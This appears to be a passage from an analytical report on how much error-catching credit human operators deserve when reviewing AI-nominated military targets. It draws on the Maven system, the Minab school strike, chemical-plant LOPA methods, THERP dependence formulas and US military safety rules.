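Even if they were, the machine may have made no mistake. If Maven labelled the object a vehicle, the nomination was correct, and the commander or someone advising him wrongly inferred that the people inside were a threat. Manson reports that early in the project, Microsoft found it too hard to distinguish kinds of people and objects and proposed using only two classes, people and vehicles. Such software can score high on accuracy because it leaves the hardest part of the identification to the operator. A catch rate for the label "vehicle" would not measure how often operators then mistake a labourer's car for a fighter's.

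According to Manson, Maven also arrived at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi reports that civilian harm there increased when Maven was introduced and finds no evidence that the software reduced harm. The number of American strikes Maven aided remains classified, so researchers cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. They can still compare the periods before and after it arrived.

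Other changes make such a comparison hard to interpret. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. Looser rules could increase civilian deaths whether or not the software helped.

More strikes could also raise the number of mistakes while the error rate fell. If the share of strikes that hit a misidentified target fell from 10% of 20 strikes to 6% of 50, the number of such strikes would rise from two to three. Civilian deaths also cannot be counted as misidentifications, since a strike on a correctly identified fighter can kill people nearby. The Somalia analysis is evidence against claims that Maven visibly protected civilians there, but it does not show whether operators caught more or fewer of the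 software's errors.

### How much review time a thousand targets leave

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The military had chosen many of them long before. Human reviewers would also have looked at them again 24 to 48 hours beforehand, according to Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds, but that would be the review time per target only if one person had reviewed them all on the day of the strikes.

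No official account gives the number of reviewers, so the table shows results for different assumed numbers. These results were calculated assuming that each target is reviewed once, by one person, and that reviewers do no other work.

| Assumed staffing | Targets | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Ten reviewers, 12 hours each | 1,000 | 7 minutes |
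| Ten reviewers, 12 hours a day for two days | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| Fifty reviewers, 12 hours a day for two days | 1,000 | 72 minutes |
| One person, 12 hours a day for two weeks | 2,000 | 5 minutes |

If a lawyer, an imagery specialist and a commander from the same pool of reviewers all had to look at every target, each would have a third of the time shown.

The last row is based on a claim by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in Iran in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, the Iraq figure comes to 52 to 104 hours of work per target. Sankar was promoting his company's software. He was also describing planning, not review, so other people may have spent much longer checking the targets.

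The pace later slowed. The Trump administration counted 11,000 targets by the 32nd day of the war, or about 340 a day. The same number of reviewers would have had about three times as long for each target as on the first day. A catch rate measured over the whole campaign could therefore hide a lower rate at the start.

Targets struck and targets nominated are also separate counts. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the software made roughly 1,000 suggestions on the first day. Neither account reports how many suggestions people rejected.

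### How the Minab school stayed on the target list

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry found US forces likely responsible. The fullest account of the later inquiry is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials who took part in that inquiry.

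The death toll from the Minab school airstrike varies by source. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the Minab prosecutor's April count of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a teacher's unborn child. The news outlet Drop Site also counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times put the toll at 168 or more.

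The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

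In early 2026 the site was entered into Maven, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. This was a false nomination under the definition used here, even though no image classifier had mistaken a school for a barracks. The software passed on an error in a human-maintained record.

The target then went through the usual stages of human review, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express (2026), summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. If the reviewers all relied on the same record, their agreement added little evidence that the record was right.

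Newer images alone might not have been enough for reviewers to notice the school. The military used seven-year-old imagery, according to the New York Times, as cited by The Decoder. Imagery from early 2019 would have been taken after the walls and playground appeared. If that date is right, reviewers either did not look closely at the school or interpreted what they saw according to the database entry.

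In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI. By September, officials from the inquiry were also blaming excessive reliance on Maven, along with the rushed schedule and cuts to civilian protection staff. These accounts are compatible, because the March sources explained why the nomination was false and the inquiry officials also explained why nobody stopped it.

Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it is unclear why. Palantir said that identifying such deficiencies was not its responsibility and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If reviewers leave a check to software that does not perform it, the check is not done. At Minab, some staff apparently relied on the software to compensate for problems in the data, whereas the Patriot programme before 2003 had relied on crews to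 compensate for the software, without testing whether they could.

A civilian harm review or target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, might also have caught the error. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and no one from that team reviewed the site. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg could not say whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school. It is also unclear whether anyone vetted the target.

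Minab is the one known misidentification among roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which implies a system misidentification rate of at least about 0.1% for that day. The true rate may be higher, because a misidentified empty warehouse would attract much less attention than a school full of children. The catch rate is unknown, because the public record would look the same whether reviewers had removed 50 other outdated entries from the list or none.

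### The case for faster targeting

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that AI helps personnel process vast amounts of information quickly while humans make the final decisions on what to attack and when. If software assembles the target list, staff should have more time to judge what is on it. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that Maven had cut much of this work from hours to several minutes.

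Whether staff spend the time saved on judgement depends on how many targets commanders then demand. A staff with 100 hours for review can spend an hour on each of 100 targets but only six minutes on each of 1,000. Before the Iran war, the order for an overwhelming first strike shortened the schedule for finalising targets, so at least some of the time saved went into striking more targets sooner.

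Cooper's statement that humans decide is consistent with any catch rate, including zero. People approved the Minab target, and the Lavender officers said a person authorised every bombing. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

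A stronger argument is that people working without these systems also make deadly mistakes, as they did in Uruzgan and Kabul. Maven's backers hoped that greater accuracy would protect civilians. In Ukraine, according to Manson's sources, American algorithms found Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Anger could lower a human reviewer's catch rate. Software doesn't get angry, but people still chose Lavender's training data and threshold.

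AI might also have prevented the Minab strike. Albergotti argues that software could have found the school by examining satellite imagery more closely or searching the internet, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some.

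Such a function would provide a useful second check if it used sources outside the target database. It could also make reviewers less careful with targets it did not flag. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of outdated entries on their own. If the function catches 60% and reviewers still catch half of the rest, together they catch 80%. If reviewers stop looking at unflagged targets, the total falls to 60%, and most of the improvement is lost. Palantir has not said how many errors the function misses.

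### What a military would have to release

The Pentagon has not released its Minab report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that a House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final version to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The report could explain why reviewers missed one error, but calculating the share of errors they catch also requires a count of the ones they caught.

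To measure misidentification, a military would first have to count every nomination, including those that operators rejected, postponed or never opened. It would then have to investigate random samples of both approved and rejected nominations. The following figures are invented.

| | Nominations | Investigated | Found false | Estimated false in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 900 | 100 | 4 | 36 |
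| Rejected | 100 | 50 | 30 | 60 |

Operators rejected 60 of an estimated 96 false nominations, a catch rate of about 63%. They also rejected about 40 of 904 correct nominations, a wrongful rejection rate of 4%. The system misidentification rate is 4%.

The catch rate in this example is imprecise, mainly because investigators found only four false approvals. Accounting only for chance in the sample of approved nominations, the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 86%. If investigators examined 400 approved nominations and found 16 false ones, the range would narrow to between 51% and 74%.

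As in a trial, investigators would need evidence from a source independent of the targeting database, because anyone who relied on that database would have marked the Minab school as a correct nomination. Investigators would also have to publish how they define a correct target, since Lavender's accuracy score could change depending on whether a civil defence worker counted as a militant.

The military should give separate figures for each version of the software, each threshold and each level of workload, because all three can change while the name of the system stays the same. When a reviewer rejects a nomination, the military should also record the stage of review, the time the reviewer spent on it and the reason for the rejection, since reviewers also reject correctly identified targets on legal grounds.

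A military may worry that publishing these figures would help an enemy learn which decoys work. It could release totals without names, locations or kinds of error, or wait until it has replaced the software. For the opening day in Iran, a useful start would be to publish how many proposed targets reviewers removed, and how many of those they removed because the site was no longer military.

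## How much risk reduction an assessment may credit to the operator

Anyone assessing the safety of a targeting system has to decide how much protection, if any, the operator provides. Engineers at chemical plants and refineries routinely use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) to make the same kind of decision, because many accidents there can happen only if somebody fails to act on an alarm. A safeguard's *risk credit* is the factor by which its presence lowers the assessment's estimate of error.

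### How chemical plants credit a person

Suppose a faulty level control would overfill a tank once in ten years. If an operator responding to an alarm stops nine overfills in ten, the tank overfills once in 100 years. Adding a shut-off valve that also works nine times in ten reduces this to once in 1,000 years. Engineers calculate this by multiplying the original overfill rate by each safeguard's *probability of failure on demand*, which here is 0.1 for both the operator and the valve. The result is valid only if the two do not tend to fail together.

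When confirming targets, the operator fails on demand by approving a false nomination. The probability of failure is therefore 1 − *c*, where *c* is the catch rate, the share of false nominations the operator catches. The risk credit is 1/(1 − *c*), so a credit of ten requires a catch rate of 90%. The trained personnel in the seabed experiment caught 73% to 79% of false nominations, for a credit of 3.7 to 4.8.

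*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists four conditions that a safeguard must meet before it receives any credit. It must be specific to the hazard, independent of whatever caused the problem, dependable enough to justify the claimed failure probability, and auditable, so that others can check the claim. *LOPA and Human Factors*, from the American consultancy Process Improvement Institute, sets similar conditions and adds that the plant must maintain the safeguard and review it periodically.

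The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide on an industry website, puts the failure probability of an alarm with an operator's response at 0.1, the usual figure, provided that the alarm shares no transmitter, network or other hardware with the original fault. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, allows credit for reducing risk by a factor of no more than ten for a protection layer that runs on the ordinary control system, as many alarms do. Both figures are conventions, and neither measures how a particular operator performs.

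Even this modest credit is controversial. According to Process Improvement Institute, some companies give human safeguards no credit, partly because error rates are hard to estimate and to measure on site. In a later paper, Process Improvement Institute (2026) defends the credit, arguing that instruments fail too and that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a method that Stack and Delanoy developed at Dow Chemical because safety teams often struggled to tell whether they were taking the right credit.

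The argument about false alarms applies to targeting better than the factor of ten does. A false nomination is a kind of false alarm, so a confirming operator needs the ability that the consultancy praises. But the factor of ten is for people responding to real alarms. A plant operator hears a warning that something is wrong, whereas a confirming operator sees an object labelled as a target and has to notice any error unprompted.

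The credit also leaves out wrongful rejections, so an operator who rejected 90% of nominations at random would earn a credit of ten. An assessment should therefore state the wrongful rejection rate, *w*, beside the credit.

### What dependence does to the credit

Nuclear engineers have a standard way to adjust for human errors that are not independent. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook, starts with *k*, the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing earlier has affected it. The assessor then chooses one of five levels of dependence on the preceding task, based on how close the tasks are in time and place and how closely their functions relate. Each level has a formula for the probability of failing the second task after the first has failed.

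The table applies these formulas to an operator who alone misses 10% of errors (*k* = 0.1) and to software whose nominations are false 5% of the time.

| Dependence | Formula | Operator's miss probability | Share of all nominations both false and approved | Risk credit | Credit if *k* were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.10 | 0.5% | 10 | No limit |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.73% | 6.9 | 20 |
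| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.23 | 1.14% | 4.4 | 7 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.55 | 2.75% | 1.8 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 1 |

If operators also reject 5% of correct nominations, the system misidentification rate is 0.55% with zero dependence and 3.0% with high dependence.

All five formulas have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where the degree of dependence *a* is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. The catch rate is then (1 − *a*) times what it would be if the operator's errors were independent, so high dependence halves it. The last column of the table follows from the same formula. With moderate dependence, even an operator who never made a mistake alone would be credited with only a sevenfold risk reduction. To get a factor of ten, an army would have to reduce the dependence, for example by giving the operator a different sensor, because training that lowered *k* would not be enough.

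These percentages have little evidence behind them. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them, but that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, also criticise the levels for covering the range of possible dependence unevenly. No level falls between 14.3% and 50%, for instance, or between 50% and 100%.

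Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from the errors of students running a simulated nuclear reactor. Let *w*₁ be the number of trials in which the first action failed and *m* the number in which both failed. Then

*a* = (*m* − *w*₁*k*) / [*w*₁(1 − *k*)]

The eight listed pairs of actions gave dependence estimates from 20% to 100%, well above the 5% for low dependence. Each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials and one or two double failures. It also assumes that *k* is 0.001, a standard value from another method, although the students made far more errors than that. One of the actions failed in about a third of trials. If *k* for that action were a third, its estimated dependence on an earlier one would fall from 53% to about 30%. The true value could lie between these figures, because some of those failures may have resulted from earlier mistakes.

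THERP also fits a classifier and an operator only loosely, because Swain and Guttmann designed it for successive human actions. In the earlier example of easy and ambiguous objects, the operator missed 16% of all non-targets but 51% of false nominations, which gives an *a* of about 41%. But anyone who knows the 51% already has the catch rate and doesn't need the formula. THERP is most useful at the design stage, when an engineer has only the operator's separate error rate and wants to see how much dependence could reduce the planned credit.

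If three human reviewers in a chain each miss 10% of false nominations independently, one in 1,000 gets past them all. If each reviewer after the first depends heavily on the one before, and so misses 55% of the false nominations that get that far, about 30 in 1,000 get past them all (0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55). At Minab, where reviewers may all have relied on the same outdated record, the dependence could have been nearly complete.

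### The four conditions applied to target confirmation

The operator's task must specifically include checking whether the object is what the software says it is. Confirmation often combines this check with other decisions, such as whether an attack is lawful, which target is most urgent and which weapon to use. The second look after the Tornado shootdown controlled when launchers were ready to fire but did not require anyone to re-examine the track. An army could meet this condition by making one named person answer a separate question about identity and giving that person the information needed to answer it.

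Under the independence rule for plant alarms, a tank gunner who checks a nomination on the classifier's infrared image would earn no credit, because the gunner and the classifier depend on the same camera. This may be too strict, because the rule deals with broken equipment, such as a level sensor that gives the same false reading to the control system and the alarm. In targeting, the image may be accurate but the classifier may have misinterpreted it, and a person looking at the same image could notice. Whether gunners do notice has to be measured, by testing how often they and the classifier err on the same objects.

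An error in a shared database is more like the plant's broken sensor, because it gives the operator and the software the same false information. An assessor should not credit a reviewer with catching errors in a record if that record is the reviewer's only evidence.

The operator must be dependable, catching false nominations as often as the assessment claims, even in bad conditions. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists the operator's time to respond, the operator's training and the reliability of the alarm equipment among the factors that determine the failure probability, and it considers floods of alarms. INERIS, the French industrial risk institute, also includes response time among its criteria for human safeguards. A targeting assessment would need a catch rate for the heaviest workload it covers, not an average over quiet and busy periods.

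An assessor must be able to audit the claimed risk reduction after the system enters service. The army would have to investigate samples of approved and rejected nominations, as described earlier, and keep the image and other information the operator saw. Planted nominations could supply some of the evidence where it is safe to use them.

There is not enough evidence to show that the publicly described systems meet all four conditions. Their operators may still catch some misidentifications, but a LOPA assessor would not credit them with risk reduction, because LOPA requires evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it.

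### What American military rules require

MIL-STD-882E is the US military's main system safety standard. Assessors must consider hazards from AI and autonomous weapons under it, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. The standard sorts software into five control categories. The strictest is for software that controls hazardous equipment with no time for anyone to intervene, and the fifth is for software with no effect on safety. Among the other three, the category depends partly on whether a person or an independent safeguard could prevent the accident.

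The category and the severity of the possible accident determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. When an accident could kill, software that controls the equipment directly gets the most thorough treatment, including analysis of its code. Software that only supplies information for an operator's decision can fall two levels lower, where the standard does not call for code analysis. A developer could argue that nomination software belongs at that lower level, since the weapon does not fire unless the operator acts. The assessment would then credit the operator by requiring less scrutiny of the software, even though no one had measured how often operators catch misidentifications.

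The same standard ranks procedures and training among the least preferred ways of controlling a hazard, below design changes, engineered safeguards and warning devices. This is a reason for caution in crediting risk reduction to the operator.

882E appears to be the current edition of the standard. A supplement by the U.S. Air Force (2026), dated 1 May, still uses the amended version of 882E. DeLuca reported in a 2024 presentation that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The presentation also outlined plans for a possible 882F, but no such edition appears to be public.

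The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires every weapon it covers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and make clear which actions are theirs. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Testing and training together must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended.

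The directive also makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability "for the performance of autonomy in weapon systems". Such a threshold could cover the software but leave the operator's performance unmeasured. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving the phrase about human judgment as ambiguous as in the 2012 version. The Senate's draft of this year's defence bill would require similar judgment in planning attacks with AI, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill does not explain what that involves either.

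Neither MIL-STD-882E nor the directive sets a number for operator credit, and the revision the president ordered may not add one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system. An operator who can reject any nomination has that ability, even if they catch few of the false ones. The memorandum also orders the Pentagon and intelligence leaders to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI, which could include a way to measure catch rates.

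CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the update to the directive was due by 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and no revised text appears to be public. For the first time, the directive will have a fixed review cycle. The yearly reviews could help keep a numerical rule up to date if the Pentagon adopted one.

Current projects may not collect the data such a rule would need. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which help identify targets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects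 out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, an army can't tell whether a catch rate from a trial still holds in service.

### Full credit, no credit or measured credit

Multiplying the machine's error rate by the operator's treats the operator as an independent check, which can understate false approvals. If the operator in the table is highly dependent on the classifier, multiplication predicts 5 false approvals per 1,000 nominations when there would be 27 or 28. General Murray's remark that a human would check the algorithm before firing suggests treating the operator as an independent check. Supporters of this approach can argue that trained people do catch machine errors, so an assessment that ignores them will overstate the danger.

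A stricter assessor would give the operator no credit until someone has measured the catch rate. Until then, the software would have to be acceptable even if the operator approved every nomination. This prevents a developer from using an untested operator to excuse a poor classifier. However, some useful systems would fail the assessment, and a commander told that the operator earns no credit might see little reason to keep one.

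Operators who reject correct nominations more often than false ones raise the system's misidentification rate above the software's. An assessor who gives operators zero credit and uses the software's rate alone therefore assumes that they do at least as well as random rejection.

The third approach credits only the measured catch rate, with its uncertainty, for the conditions of the test. Suppose operators reject 80 of 100 representative false nominations. The best estimate of the credit is a factor of five, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.4 to 7.9. A cautious assessor would use 3.4. If 5% of the software's nominations are false, the assessor would then plan for 1.5% of all nominations to be both false and approved, although the best estimate is 1%. With 800 rejections out of 1,000, the cautious credit would rise to about 4.4. Both cautious credits should be lower if a few operators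 made most of the decisions.

A catch rate with a confidence interval may look more certain than it is, because the interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for a new decoy, a degraded video link or a commander who doubles the number of targets. The assessment should list the software version, type of object, sensor, workload and training that the test covered. If any of these changes substantially, the credit should return to one until operators have taken a new test. Retesting would be expensive for software that changes every few weeks. A developer who cannot afford to retest each version can still use a new one, but has to justify it on the classifier's performance alone.

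Measured credit is the best supported of the three approaches. It is equivalent to zero credit until the operators have been tested, and then it credits them with the risk reduction they demonstrated.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gives a broader reason to refuse credit without evidence. Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can legitimise flawed systems, because agencies and vendors can point to the human instead of fixing the algorithm or taking responsibility for it. He wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. Green writes about government algorithms in general, but his criticism would also apply to a targeting programme that answers questions about accuracy by mentioning the operator.

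European law shows that a rule can require oversight without requiring it to work. The EU's AI Act, which exempts systems used only for military purposes, requires providers of high-risk AI to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this duty falls on the company that supplies the system, although the bias also has causes in the organisation that uses it. A weapons manufacturer has a similar problem when it claims credit for the risk an operator removes, because the army decides how much training and time that operator gets. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the bias is hard to prove when nobody knows what the right decision was.

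The main reply to Green is that operators bring context no classifier has. An operator may know that a convoy is driving away from friendly troops, that farmers carry pipes along a certain road, or that a clinic opened next door last week. Some of this information never reaches the software. Removing operators because they are unreliable would also remove the only check that could use that information.

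The reply is a good argument for keeping an operator, but it does not establish how much credit the operator deserves. The screener who noticed that the Uruzgan convoy was leaving had the relevant context, and the strike still went ahead. The trial proposed earlier would measure how much context helps by giving some operators only the video and others radio traffic, maps and intelligence as well. If the second group caught more false nominations, an assessor could credit its higher detection rate to units that have that information in the field.
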